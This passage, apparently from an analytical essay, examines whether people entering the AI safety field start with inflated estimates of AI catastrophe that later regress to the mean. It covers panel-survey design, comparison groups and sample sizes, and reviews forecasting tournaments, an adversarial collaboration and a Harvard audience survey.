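The question must stay the same each time, including the event, deadline and answer format. Researchers should also record how much people have read, why they applied and what they count as a catastrophe. Otherwise, researchers could mistake a change in how people define catastrophe for a change in belief.

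Applicants might exaggerate their worry if they think it will help them get a place, then give more honest answers once they have one. The average would fall even though nobody had changed their mind. People outside the programme should therefore run the survey, hide the answers from the selectors and link each person's replies with a private code. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* matched 89 people's answers from before and after the event. Their median afterwards was 70%, which may partly reflect what they had just heard, so a panel should not survey people straight after a persuasive talk or an orientation week.

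Anonymous surveys can still produce inaccurate data. When Frey and Meier ran an anonymous online survey of Zurich students, 73% said they gave to the funds, compared with 68% in the university's records. Either some students answered untruthfully or generous students were more likely to reply. The most worried applicants may also be the most likely to answer questions about AI risk.

Researchers can measure the noise in people's answers by repeating the baseline survey a few days later, before anyone joins. They can skip the repeat if they only want the average drift of all entrants, but they need it if they or the programme select people by their first answers, because the highest of those would tend to fall on a retest even if nobody's views had changed. In that case, they should select people by the first answer and measure change from the second.

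### Whom to compare entrants with

Medical researchers usually deal with regression to the mean by selecting a control group in the same way as the treated group. *The mean side of the force* (Cambridge University Press, 2022) gives the example of a trial that admits only people with a diastolic blood pressure of at least 95 mmHg. Their average will fall even without treatment, so the researchers randomly assign patients to the treatment or a control. Regression lowers both groups' averages equally, and the difference between them measures the treatment's effect.

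In a study of entrants, a control group selected in the same way would hide the regression that the study is meant to detect. Applicants who narrowly missed a place wanted to join as much as those who got one, so their estimates probably contain the same upward error. If both groups then learn equally, their estimates will fall by similar amounts. The difference between the groups would instead measure the effect of joining, including the influence of colleagues.

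To detect regression, the study also needs people whom worry did not select, such as AI researchers who have never applied to a safety programme. The calculation for either comparison is

relative drift = (entrants' later average − entrants' first average) − (comparison group's later average − comparison group's first average)

with all averages in log-odds. Suppose a study produced these results:

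| Group | Change in log-odds | Change relative to AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| AI researchers who never applied | +0.10 | 0 |
| Narrowly rejected applicants | −0.34 | −0.44 |
| Entrants | −0.14 | −0.24 |

News during the study raised estimates by 0.10. The rejected applicants' estimates fell by 0.44 relative to the AI researchers', as expected if the applicants had corrected errors that led them to apply. The entrants' estimates fell by 0.20 less than the rejected applicants', perhaps because worried colleagues pushed them up. Comparing the entrants only with the rejected applicants would have shown a relative rise of 0.20 and missed the regression.

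Comparing entrants with rejected applicants assumes that the rejected applicants keep learning about AI risk. If they stop reading about it, they keep their errors, and researchers can't separate the influence of colleagues from the effect of learning. Researchers could reduce this problem by paying some people in each group to read the same material. Rejected applicants may also join the field through another programme. Of the 647 alumni in *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, 139 had completed more than one fellowship.

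People who considered joining but never applied are another possible comparison group. They resemble entrants in background and have usually read some of the same material. But if worry made them consider joining, their estimates are also too high on average, though probably by less. The difference in drift between the two groups would then understate the regression.

The researchers can match entrants with AI researchers by age, occupation or reading, but not by their first estimate of the risk, because that would cancel the effect. If two people both start at 40% and one joins the field for reasons unrelated to the error in that estimate, their expected error is the same. Their estimates would then tend to fall together, even if error in the first estimates explains the drift.

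The study should keep surveying everyone who answered the first survey, including those who leave the field. *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?* reports a preliminary count in which about 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. Suppose a fifth of entrants leave, and their log-odds of catastrophe have fallen by 1.40 while everyone else's have fallen by 0.20. The average fall is 0.44, from 23% to 16%, but a survey of only those who stayed would show a fall from 23% to 20%. If people instead leave because they have come to think catastrophe is unavoidable, such a survey would overstate the fall.

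### How many people the study needs

The number of people depends on the size of the drift, d, and on how much individual changes vary. If s is the standard deviation of those changes, the number of entrants needed to detect an average change is about

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × s² / d²

The 1.96 is for a two-sided test at the 5% level, which finds a change 5% of the time when there is none. The 0.84 is for 80% power, an 80% chance of detecting a real drift of size d. In the earlier example, the predicted drift is 0.44 when the noise share is one half and entrants have lost half their noise. Detecting that drift with a standard deviation of 1.2 requires about 58 entrants. With a comparison group, it requires about 117 people in each group, because the difference between two averages is less certain than either average.

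The table applies the same formula to other drifts, using unrounded values.

| Situation | Drift | Entrants alone | Each group, with a comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noise share of one half, first survey at entry, last after a year | 0.81 | 17 | 34 |
| Main example | 0.44 | 58 | 117 |
| As in the first row, but first survey four weeks after entry | 0.38 | 80 | 160 |
| Initial gap of only 0.48, noise share of one half, full learning | 0.24 | 196 | 392 |
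| As in the first row, but first survey twelve weeks after entry | 0.16 | 460 | 921 |

Waiting twelve weeks to start would make the study 27 times as large. The 0.48 gap is between AI experts and existential-risk experts in the 2022 forecasting tournament. If it is closer to the truth than the larger gaps between separate surveys, the study will need several hundred people in each group.

The standard deviation of 1.2 for individual changes is an assumption. If answer noise has a variance of 0.25, it adds 0.50 to the variance of those changes, because it affects both the first and last answers. Asking everyone twice at both the start and the end, then averaging each pair of answers, would halve that contribution and reduce the required number of entrants from 58 to 48.

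A large fellowship could supply enough people for the main example. About 2,200 people applied to the summer 2026 MATS cohort (MATS, 2026), and MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports about 120 places per cohort. If a quarter of participants dropped out of the study, researchers would have to recruit about 156 entrants to keep 117, which would take two cohorts. There would be plenty of rejected applicants, though only some would have come close to getting a place.

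### Patterns that point to selection on noise

A fall in entrants' estimates could have other causes, such as reassuring news or real progress in safety work. Selection on noise also affects whose estimates we should expect to change, and when.

Entrants who begin highest should fall furthest. Reassuring news would not usually produce this pattern, because it should lower everyone's log-odds by about the same amount. Answer noise is a more serious alternative explanation. *When correcting for regression to the mean is worse than no correction* shows that measurement error alone makes high starters fall, and that two surveys can't separate this from a real difference in change. Suppose that entrants' beliefs have a variance of 1 and answer noise adds 0.25. For every 1.0 by which someone's first answer exceeds the entrants' average, their answer would fall by 0.2 the next day. After full learning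 with a noise share of one half, it would fall by 0.6. If researchers take two baseline surveys, rank people by the first and measure change from the second, the falls become zero and 0.4, so only a real change in belief produces the pattern. The paper advises against the popular statistical corrections, one of which can create false effects and hide true ones. It recommends reporting the uncorrected relationship with a measure of how repeatable the answers are.

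People who knew least when they joined should also change most, since new evidence shifts their estimates more. But beginners may also be easier to influence. Sundemo and Löfgren found that younger students' values changed more than older students' did. If an entrant's new colleagues are less worried than the entrant, their influence would look much like error correction. The researchers could check whether beginners move towards the views of well-informed people in general or only those of their own team.

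Most of the fall should come in the first years after people join, or in the first months for those who have read little. Good news soon after a cohort joins could produce the same curve. Following several cohorts would help distinguish them, because news affects everyone on the same date, whereas regression depends on when each person joined. If the 2027 and 2029 cohorts each lower their estimates during their first year, while earlier entrants' estimates hold steady, news is an unlikely explanation.

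Progress in safety work is harder to rule out as an explanation because entrants may hear about it before outsiders do. If a new technique makes AI systems safer, entrants' estimates could fall relative to other researchers' without anyone having been wrong. Asking entrants what changed their minds would provide some evidence. If they cite an argument published before they joined, it could have corrected an existing error, whereas an experiment done afterwards is new information for everyone.

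Regression to the mean should produce no relative drift among people whose entry did not depend on their estimate, such as engineers whose employer assigned them to a safety team. If their estimates fall as much as the volunteers' do, something about working in the field is probably lowering them. The students in Bauman and Rose's study who took economics courses without majoring in the subject were a similar group, and they were the ones training affected. If the engineers' average doesn't change, they may have learned little about the risk. Individual estimates would help to check this, because the estimates of engineers who are learning should move up and down even when the average stays the same.

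Sceptics should drift in the opposite direction, toward higher estimates. One participant in an online discussion of why forecasting experts give lower estimates than AI safety researchers suggested that people who put the risk below 1% don't bother to join the field. Another replied that selection also affects forecasters, since those who put the risk above 1% may already have left forecasting to work on AI safety. The second participant is right about the direction, but the effect on those who remain is small when few people leave. In the example where the top tenth join the field, everyone else's average should rise by only 0.10 in log-odds after full learning, and detecting that rise would take about 1,100 people even without a comparison group.

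Estimates should rise more among people selected for low estimates, such as those who take a job building advanced AI because they think the danger is slight. If they are the bottom tenth of the example population, their average should rise from 0.9% to 2.1%, the reverse of the entrants' fall from 23% to 11%. Alarming news could also raise sceptics' estimates, but it would be unlikely to lower entrants' estimates at the same time. Someone who answers 0% can only stay there or go up, so the survey should let people give odds as small as one in a million, and the researchers should check that the rise remains when they leave out everyone who began at zero.

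## What repeated surveys show so far

The repeated surveys below don't test the prediction directly, because none of them follows people from before they joined the AI safety field. Their participants were mostly established experts, superforecasters and members of the public. The surveys show how much people's estimates change when they debate AI risk for weeks or listen to one persuasive speaker, and how far news can shift everyone's estimates at once.

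### Four months of debate

In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, experts and superforecasters had four months to persuade one another. They made their first forecasts in private, then debated them with teammates online. The Forecasting Research Institute paid cash prizes to people whose comments and explanations their teammates found most useful. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, conclude that neither side materially changed the other's views.

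However, the AI experts' median probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, gave these figures in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). In log-odds, the medians fell by 0.72 and 0.28, so the experts' drift relative to the superforecasters was about −0.45.

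Karger puts little weight on this result. The convergence is statistically significant if every forecast counts as independent, but teammates read one another's arguments and everyone saw the same news. He suggests the debate may have persuaded some experts, or that they became less worried because AI safety was getting more attention. The experts' median was still about 8 times the superforecasters' at the end, down from 12 times at the start.

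Regression to the mean is a possible but poor explanation for the fall in the experts' estimates. It should move a group towards the average of the population it came from, but not past it, and the experts' final estimate was below the 5% that AI authors gave a year later. This comparison is rough because the AI authors' question also covered disempowerment and had no deadline.

Dropout could also have lowered the experts' median. Of the 80 experts, 39 finished, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. These counts come from the journal paper, as quoted in *Deep Analysis*, a machine-written comparison of the paper's two versions. They match the dropout rates of 51% for experts and 19% for superforecasters that a reader gave in a comment on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement.

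Because half the experts left, a fall in the median from 6% to 3% is weak evidence that individuals changed their minds. For example, if ten experts start at 3% and ten at 9%, their median is 6%. If eight of the more worried ten and two of the others then leave, the median falls to 3% although nobody has changed their mind. There is no evidence that the more worried experts were in fact more likely to leave, and the journal paper includes dropouts in some of its analyses.

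Some people with extreme views never took part. Karger suspects that the most worried experts preferred to spend their time reducing the risks, and three superforecasters told him they weren't interested because they thought the experts were wrong.

Those who did take part may not have learned much from one another. One participant recalled spending about 90 minutes on a single forecast about pandemics and often waiting more than a week for feedback, by which time they had forgotten their reasoning. Another doubted that comment threads were suited to such complicated subjects. Karger describes debates in which an expert cited the risk estimates in a book by the philosopher Toby Ord and a superforecaster dismissed them as one philosopher's opinion. In other exchanges, people revised a forecast after someone pointed out a fact they had overlooked. If most exchanges were like the argument about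 Ord, the tournament removed little estimation noise, and its small changes are weak evidence of how much noise there was.

Karger and colleagues suggest, less charitably, that people look for evidence confirming their views when nobody will soon check their accuracy. In their study, strong believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long term but not the short term. They also overestimated how worried other participants were about the long term.

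The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 short-term questions from the tournament, out of 172, whose outcomes are now known. Participants' accuracy on these questions had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. High estimates therefore don't seem to come from a general lack of forecasting skill, though they could still come from errors specific to AI catastrophe.

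### Eight weeks of structured disagreement

In April and May 2023 the institute tried an adversarial collaboration, a more intensive format in which people who disagree work together to find out why. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 people who were concerned about AI and 11 sceptics (*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*). The concerned group included AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the subject well. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were experts, and all 11 had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament.

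Each participant had a video call with someone from the other group every two weeks and had to summarise that person's views. The sceptics also read a series of essays on why this century may be unusually important, and most attended question-and-answer sessions with specialists in AI risk. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant human extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below one million, or its annual output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years. The table compares the changes in their median estimates with those in the tournament.

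| Group | First median | Last median | Change in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts, 2022 tournament | 6% | 3% | −0.72 |
| Superforecasters, 2022 tournament | 0.5% | 0.38% | −0.28 |
| Concerned group, 2023 | 25% | 20% | −0.29 |
| Sceptics, 2023 | 0.10% | 0.12% | +0.18 |

In log-odds, the sceptics' rise of 0.02 percentage points was almost two thirds as large as the concerned group's fall of five points. Relative to the sceptics, the concerned group drifted by −0.47, which closed only 8% of the initial gap of 5.8 between them.

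Five sceptics raised their estimates, four lowered them, and another gave a higher number only to correct a typing error. The sceptics' average estimate fell from 0.54% to 0.46% even though their median rose, because a few high answers dominate an average of such small percentages.

The concerned group moved more consistently, with six people lowering their estimates and nobody raising theirs. If rises and falls were equally likely and people changed their minds independently, six changes would all go the same way about 3% of the time. But the participants were following the same events during an unusually busy two months. OpenAI had just released GPT-4, and governments and the public were starting to respond.

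Three of the six gave those responses as their reason. One lowered their estimate from 60% to 30%, partly because public opinion had shifted and leading figures in AI had signed a statement about the risk. That drop accounts for more than half of the fall in the group's average, from 28.4% to 23.8%. Another went from 21% to 18% after thinking harder about regulation, which now seemed likely in the EU and the US.

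Of the other three people who changed their estimates, one gave no reason. Another moved some probability from catastrophe to an AI takeover that humanity survives, which changes the kind of disaster they expected but doesn't necessarily mean they were less worried. Only the third person's change looks like the correction of an old error. They cited a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans arose, and that evidence had been available long before the project began.

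### Comparison with the predicted drift

The drift formula gives a rough idea of how much error correction to expect in the 2023 project. The concerned group started 1.85 above the AI authors' median in log-odds. Suppose half of this gap was noise and everyone had already spent 40 hours on the subject. Another 31 hours would remove 44% of the noise and lower the group's estimate by 0.40 in log-odds, from 25% to about 18%. If they had already spent 2,000 hours, the same 31 hours would remove less than 2% of the noise and lower their log-odds by 0.01.

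The actual fall of 0.29 is closer to the figure for beginners, but the AI safety researchers in the group were not beginners, so correcting early errors should have changed their estimates very little. The news explains the fall better, and three of the six gave that explanation.

The median superforecaster's 0.38% in the tournament is a reasonable reference point for the sceptics, since most of the sceptics were superforecasters. In log-odds, it was 1.34 above their starting median. With a noise share of one half and 40 hours of earlier work, another 80 hours should have raised their log-odds by 0.45, to about 0.16%. The actual rise of 0.18 would fit if they had already corrected much of their error during the tournament, or if the noise share was lower. The project had in effect selected people who were still unworried after four months of argument, and who were therefore likely to have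 firm views.

Rosenberg and colleagues asked for a new forecast at the start of the project and measured changes from it. Random noise in the sceptics' tournament answers therefore can't explain the later rise in their forecasts, even though they were selected partly on those answers. The institute chose the concerned group based on recommendations and its own expectation that they would give more than 10%.

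The participants didn't expect to converge soon. They proposed and discussed about 250 "cruxes", questions whose answers might change people's estimates. One of the best was whether evaluators would find, by the end of 2030, that AI models can copy themselves, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For a typical pair of opponents, learning the answer would narrow their disagreement from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5 on average.

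We would expect this if much of their disagreement were persistent. According to Rosenberg and colleagues, sceptics tended to assume that the world changes slowly, while concerned participants started from the fact that many species died out when more intelligent humans arrived. By the end, each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably doesn't explain much of the gap. Personality differences are another possible explanation, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. The sceptics met more of their deadlines and spent longer on each question, and some early readers guessed that the concerned group was more open to new experiences.

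Timing was another large source of disagreement. The median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the median sceptic expected this by 2450. When the question covered the next thousand years and a wider range of disasters, including a halving of the population, the medians were 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics, a gap of only 0.44 in log-odds. But a person's expected date can reflect error as well as a lasting difference of opinion. Sceptics who saw AI arriving centuries earlier than they had expected might become much more worried about this century.

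Both groups also said they would learn a lot from seeing their peers change their minds. For the sceptics, the most informative crux was whether superforecasters would become more worried. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably because people would infer that their peers had seen surprising new evidence, though wanting to agree with them could also play a part. Either way, someone who joins a field full of worried colleagues may have one less reason to lower their own estimate if those colleagues never lower theirs.

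### One evening at Harvard

The Harvard event of March 2026 shows how quickly people who know little about AI risk can change their minds. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke for 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, a Harvard physicist, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience asked questions for another 13. About 180 people attended. Kestin and Soares could match the before and after answers of 89 of them, and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*.

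| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |

One other person had heard nothing about the subject before. The familiarity groups began with similar estimates, averaging about 50%. A rise of 12 points from that level adds 0.49 to the log-odds, which is more than the concerned group's log-odds fell in eight weeks in 2023.

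The pattern fits the earlier calculation, in which new evidence shifts people's estimates less the more evidence they already have. But that calculation assumed that new evidence is equally likely to err in either direction. At Harvard, most of the evidence came from one speaker, who argues that building superhuman AI would kill everyone. Kestin's questions gave the audience some of the other side, but a different speaker might well have lowered the same newcomers' estimates.

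The event is therefore a plausible example of how people acquire the error the prediction concerns. If Soares overstated the danger, a newcomer who left the event with an estimate of 70% and applied to an AI safety fellowship the next week would join with an estimate that later reading should lower. If he didn't, the newcomer would join better informed than before. The survey can't distinguish these possibilities, and without a later wave it can't show whether the rises lasted.

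Ten self-described experts are too few to support any conclusion. Only two of them changed their answers, and the group's average fell by four points, about as much as it would if two people each moved down one category near the middle of the scale. Kestin and Soares suggest that experts were better able to judge some counterarguments, such as the idea that language models may be easier to align because they learn from human writing. They also note that the evidence for a downward trend among experts is weak.

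Other features of the survey make even the newcomers' rise hard to interpret. Attendees may have felt some pressure to report more worry after an hour with a worried speaker, although their answers were anonymous. They described their familiarity only after the event, and the discussion might have changed how much they thought they had known. They also chose from seven ranges, so someone could move from 41% to 59% without changing their answer, while a move from 39% to 41% would count as a 20-point rise.

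People with high first estimates were no more likely than others to lower them. Noise in the answers would usually make them more likely to do so, but attendees could easily remember an answer from an hour before, and the broad ranges would hide small fluctuations.

### News that moves everyone

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel shows how much opinion can shift in less than a year. Its panellists predicted how large AI's impact on society would be by 2040, first in mid-2025 and again in April and May 2026. They used the statistician Nate Silver's scale, on which level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards, level 8 is a technology of the century, such as electricity, and level 9 is a technology of the millennium, such as agriculture. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the answers of 264 experts and superforecasters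 who answered both times, and also gives figures for the public.

| Group | Average level, 2025 | Average level, 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 | +0.20 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 | +0.39 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 | +0.07 |

A larger impact isn't the same as a higher risk. In the same wave, 57.5% of experts and 69.8% of superforecasters expected AI's effect on the United States over the next 20 years to be positive. The drift figures still show how much the choice of comparison group matters. The experts' own average rose, but they drifted by −0.19 compared with the superforecasters and +0.13 compared with the public. The negative drift could be mistaken for regression to the mean.

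The superforecasters may have been catching up. In the 2022 tournament, they gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, while the experts gave 8.6%. AI reached that level in July 2025. Across four measures of AI progress, the superforecasters gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts gave them 24.6%. Both groups had underestimated progress, so both had reason to raise their expectations, but the superforecasters had more to correct. In the same way, people outside the AI safety field who underestimate AI progress could close part of their gap with entrants.

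The averages also hide differences between individuals. Between the two waves, 15% of the matched panellists raised their forecast by more than one level and 11% lowered it by as much. If a later wave repeats the ninth wave's question about an AI catastrophe, researchers will be able to see how the same people's risk estimates respond to news. Those estimates will also be a better baseline for people entering the field than forecasts of impact are.

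An older panel moved in the opposite direction. In 2019 Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues contacted all 352 people who had answered Grace's 2016 survey and asked them again when machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (*Forecasting AI Progress*, 2022). Only 84 replied, and the researchers could match 49 of them to their earlier answers. The group's date for a 50% chance of this moved from 2062 to 2076, but with so few people, the 14-year shift could be due to chance.

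Zhang and colleagues also surveyed a new sample of researchers in 2019. These researchers gave a date of 2060, close to the full 2016 sample's 2058, although the two surveys defined the milestone slightly differently. Comparing only these two samples would suggest that opinion had hardly changed, but the 49 people who answered twice seem to have become more conservative. The new sample still expected 13 of 18 narrower achievements sooner than the 2016 respondents had. For example, the date for an AI-written bestseller moved from 2059 to 2034. Evidently, news can change people's views about particular abilities without changing when they expect AI to do everything.

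In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues also asked how likely it was that the long-run effect of such AI would be "extremely bad", for example human extinction. The median was 2%, compared with 5% when Grace and colleagues asked a similar question in 2023. The difference is 0.95 in log-odds, about half the gap between the summit attendees and the AI authors. It may reflect a real change in opinion, but the surveys reached different people at different conferences, and the median moves in jumps because researchers favor round numbers. Zhang and colleagues combined the panel's answers to this question with those of the new sample, so they don't report how the same people's estimates changed, though it may be possible to calculate this from the records.

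### Published personal histories

Some forecasters have published more than one estimate of when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive, meaning roughly AI that can do most intellectual work better and more cheaply than people. Their estimates have tended to move together. Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in 2026. Several other prominent forecasters did the same, and those who revised their dates in the first months of 2026 generally moved them earlier. This suggests that they were reacting to the same news about AI progress rather than correcting their own errors.

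Successive estimates of catastrophe would be more useful, but published ones are a biased sample of what entrants believe. People usually start publishing estimates once they are established in the field, when much of their early error may already be gone. Carlsmith, for example, had already written a long analysis of AI risk when he more than doubled his 5% estimate, so his published estimates don't show how his view changed between deciding to join the field and first publishing a number.

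People also choose whether to publish their estimates. Someone who becomes much more worried has an urgent reason to say so, but people who become less worried may just move to another job. A few people who leave write essays explaining why, which biases the sample in the other direction. People known for a high estimate may hesitate to lower it in public, and those who do may change their definition of catastrophe at the same time.

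Differences in who publishes new estimates can hide a drift in the group's average. Suppose that 60 of 100 entrants lower their log-odds of catastrophe by 0.8 and the other 40 raise theirs by 0.4, for an average change of −0.32. If 10% of those who became less worried and 30% of those who became more worried publish new estimates, six people will publish lower estimates and 12 will publish higher ones. The average change among these 18 people is zero.

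## What an absent drift would imply

Suppose researchers run a good panel study and find that, after a year in the field, entrants still put the probability of catastrophe at 23%, where they started. Perhaps error contributed little to their high estimates, or perhaps something offset the regression to the mean.

Even if entrants' average estimate held steady, the gap between them and people outside the field may have changed. If AI researchers who never applied raised their average estimate from 5% to 10% over the same year, the gap shrank by 0.75 in log-odds, which is a large relative drift. If neither average moved, the gap persisted through a year of learning, which is harder to explain.

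### Entrants who knew more

On the knowledge account, entrants' estimates were well founded from the start, so they don't fall. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025) provides some support. It surveyed 111 AI experts, most of them academics, on how well they knew four ideas from AI safety. One was instrumental convergence, the tendency of intelligent agents to pursue certain subgoals, such as self-preservation, whatever their final goals are. About 63% had never heard of it or knew only the name.

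People who knew AI safety concepts were more worried. Among those familiar with scalable oversight (methods for supervising AI systems that are more capable than people), 15% agreed that we can always turn off AIs that behave badly, compared with 41% of the rest. Familiarity with instrumental convergence correlated at −0.23 with the belief that catastrophic risks are overstated. Field suggests that some scepticism comes from not knowing the research.

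A survey taken at one date can't show whether knowledge or worry came first. Learning about instrumental convergence may make people worry, but worried people also have more reason to read about it, and anyone who joins the field for any reason will pick up its vocabulary. Safety researchers made up about 9% of the sample, and their average agreement that the risks are overstated was 1.3 standard deviations below the full sample's. If their familiarity with instrumental convergence was 1.5 standard deviations above average, which is a guess, they alone would produce a correlation of about −0.20, even if knowledge and worry were unrelated both among safety researchers and among the other respondents. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and those interested in AI safety may have been the most likely to reply. In the much larger 2023 survey of AI authors, people who had thought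 little about the subject gave the same median estimate as everyone else.

To test whether entrants know something that others don't, experimenters could pay randomly chosen AI researchers to spend 40 hours studying the field's main arguments and the best replies to them. If the participants' estimates rose from 5% towards 23%, entrants probably did know something that others didn't. But the gap would then close as outsiders learned, so a difference in knowledge can explain a lasting gap only if outsiders learn little.

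### Entrants who had already discounted their estimates

Entrants may also have allowed for their own error before joining, in which case the martingale property implies no expected fall in their estimates. *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence* (Sempere, 2023) separates the probability that an argument or model implies from the probability a person should hold after allowing for the chance that the argument is flawed. Sempere, a forecaster, has the impression that some of the most worried people don't make this allowance. One reader who replied to him found the arguments of well-informed, worried people persuasive, but marked everything down because of concerns like Sempere's and ended up near 5%.

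A panel could ask applicants what probability of catastrophe the arguments alone imply and what probability they themselves give. If they answer 40% to the first and 23% to the second, they have already discounted the arguments. Their later estimates should move in both directions, and those who started highest should be no more likely to fall than the others. Like superior knowledge, discounting explains a steady average better than a steady gap between high and low estimates, because people with the same prior should still converge as they learn the same things.

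### Lasting differences and missing evidence

A gap in estimates can persist as people learn more if it comes from lasting differences between them. Field found two clusters of belief. People in one tend to see future AI as a controllable tool without goals of its own and think catastrophic risks are overstated. People in the other expect advanced AI to develop drives for self-preservation and control. The survey defined artificial general intelligence for everyone as AI that is better at scientific and technical research than the best human scientists, so the disagreement was not about what the term meant.

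If worldviews like these explain the gap, a conditional question should narrow it. Entrants and outsiders might give similar answers when asked how likely a catastrophe would be if AI systems developed goals of their own. The gap in log-odds should also stay about the same as news arrives. But a worldview can still contain estimation noise. Whether people can always switch off a misbehaving AI, for example, is a factual question, and the right experiment might change many people's minds about it.

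Perhaps a year in the field brings entrants little new evidence. They would then keep their original errors, and the panel wouldn't have tested the prediction. Comparing each person's answers over time would help to check this. In the earlier example where a fifth of the variance in answers was answer noise, answers to two surveys a day apart have a correlation of 0.8. If the correlation is still 0.8 after a year, people's beliefs have hardly moved relative to one another. In an unselected group with a noise share of one half, full learning would reduce the correlation to about 0.52.

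Field also had each participant read one of four short passages. Three were warnings about technology, and the fourth was a magazine article that did not discuss existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but the changes were too small to rule out chance. Field sees this as a sign of firm worldviews, but the evidence is weak. Each reading took less than five minutes, and only 87 people continued past it. That is about 22 per passage, too few to detect anything but a large effect.

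### One-sided arguments

Entrants might learn a lot and still keep their errors if most of what they read supports the view they arrived with. Sempere argues that a small, intelligent community has spent years producing arguments for AI risk and that no comparable group has spent as long looking for arguments against it. Someone who thinks the risk is one in a million won't spend a career arguing that, so the strongest sceptical case may never get written. The objections that do appear will look weak beside replies that full-time researchers have polished.

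Sempere quotes fellow forecasters who compare the AI risk debate with Christian apologetics, where full-time defenders far outnumber full-time critics. They acknowledge that this imbalance doesn't make a view false, since defenders of evolution also compiled long lists of answers to creationists. But it does make winning most of the debates poor evidence of being right. Sempere puts the risk at around 10%, so he is arguing against much higher estimates.

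He also points to a selection effect among people who hear the arguments. Suppose the case for high risk has five steps, each of which 80% of people find convincing, and people stop listening at the first step they reject. Only 33% accept all five. But 80% of people would accept whichever step a given sceptic rejects, so believers can honestly report that each sceptic's objection seems wrong to most people. Sceptics who stop at step two never hear step five, so they can't point out any flaws in it.

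One-sided reading can cancel regression to the mean even if entrants weigh each argument sensibly. Suppose each argument for high risk adds 0.05 to an entrant's log-odds and each argument against subtracts 0.05. If an entrant reads 50 arguments for and 32 against, their log-odds rise by 0.90. This offsets the fall of 0.88 that the formula predicts for a noise share of one half.

Rob Bensinger, who works in communications at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replied that correct arguments also accumulate and spread, so a large stock of arguments for AI risk is not itself a sign of filtering. He wrote that critics need to explain why the people making those arguments would go wrong. He thinks the incentives in machine learning, a far larger field, favour playing down or ignoring the danger. His own institute was founded to speed up advanced AI, became worried only after a few years,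 and lost the support of its first big donor as a result. He also argues that after decades of debate, anyone can find the main arguments on both sides with a little searching, and that a bias in who looks for new arguments would matter more for the tenth argument than for the thousandth. He concludes that selection is a real but minor influence.

Bensinger is right that the number of arguments proves nothing, and his institute's history is a fair counterexample to the idea that its people simply believed what suited them. His point about searching is less convincing, because no search can find a case that nobody has developed. The disagreement could be tested by paying able sceptics to develop their case for a year, then giving the result to a random half of a panel of people entering the field. If that half lowered their estimates and the other half didn't, one-sided reading would be a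 good explanation for the absence of a fall in estimates after people join.

### Bad news and later conversions

News can also offset a fall, even in a study with a comparison group, if entrants hear it first. Suppose 40% of entrants learn of an experiment and triple their odds of catastrophe as a result, while outsiders hear nothing. The entrants' average log-odds would rise by 0.44, enough to cancel the regression expected when the noise share is one half and entrants have lost half their noise, even though nobody has reasoned badly. Researchers could check for this by describing the experiment to the comparison group and seeing whether its estimates rise as much as those of the entrants who knew about it.

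People may also have joined for reasons other than worry and become worried later. Their estimates would not have been unusually high when they joined, so regression to the mean would not lower them. Becoming worried later would normally raise their estimates, but a panel could miss the rise if it happened before the first survey, perhaps during an introductory course. An average could also hide it. If half the entrants joined out of worry and their estimates fell by 0.44, while the other half joined for other reasons and their estimates rose by 0.44, the overall change would be zero. Researchers could separate the two groups if they had asked people at the start why they were applying.

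### Colleagues and careers

People who join the field may also keep a high estimate for reasons unrelated to evidence. Their friendships, income and reputation can come to depend on the problem being serious. Sempere notes that people who move to the San Francisco Bay Area, where much of the field is based, often become more worried, and he suspects social pressure. Bensinger thinks the wider culture exerts a stronger pressure toward lower estimates, because the idea of AI killing everyone sounds absurd. In his experience, having colleagues to discuss the idea with makes it easier to assess.

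Bensinger also suggested that by 2023 the effective altruism community rewarded medium-sized estimates, high enough to look serious but not high enough to look strange. That pressure would lower some estimates and raise others. If half of the entrants moved from 60% to 40% and the other half from 10% to 20%, each half would move by 0.81 in log-odds and the average log-odds would stay the same. The highest initial estimates would fall, as they would under regression to the mean, but because of conformity. Colleagues' influence would be easier to detect if entrants gave lower estimates in anonymous surveys than under their own names, or if people lowered their estimates soon after moving to unrelated jobs.

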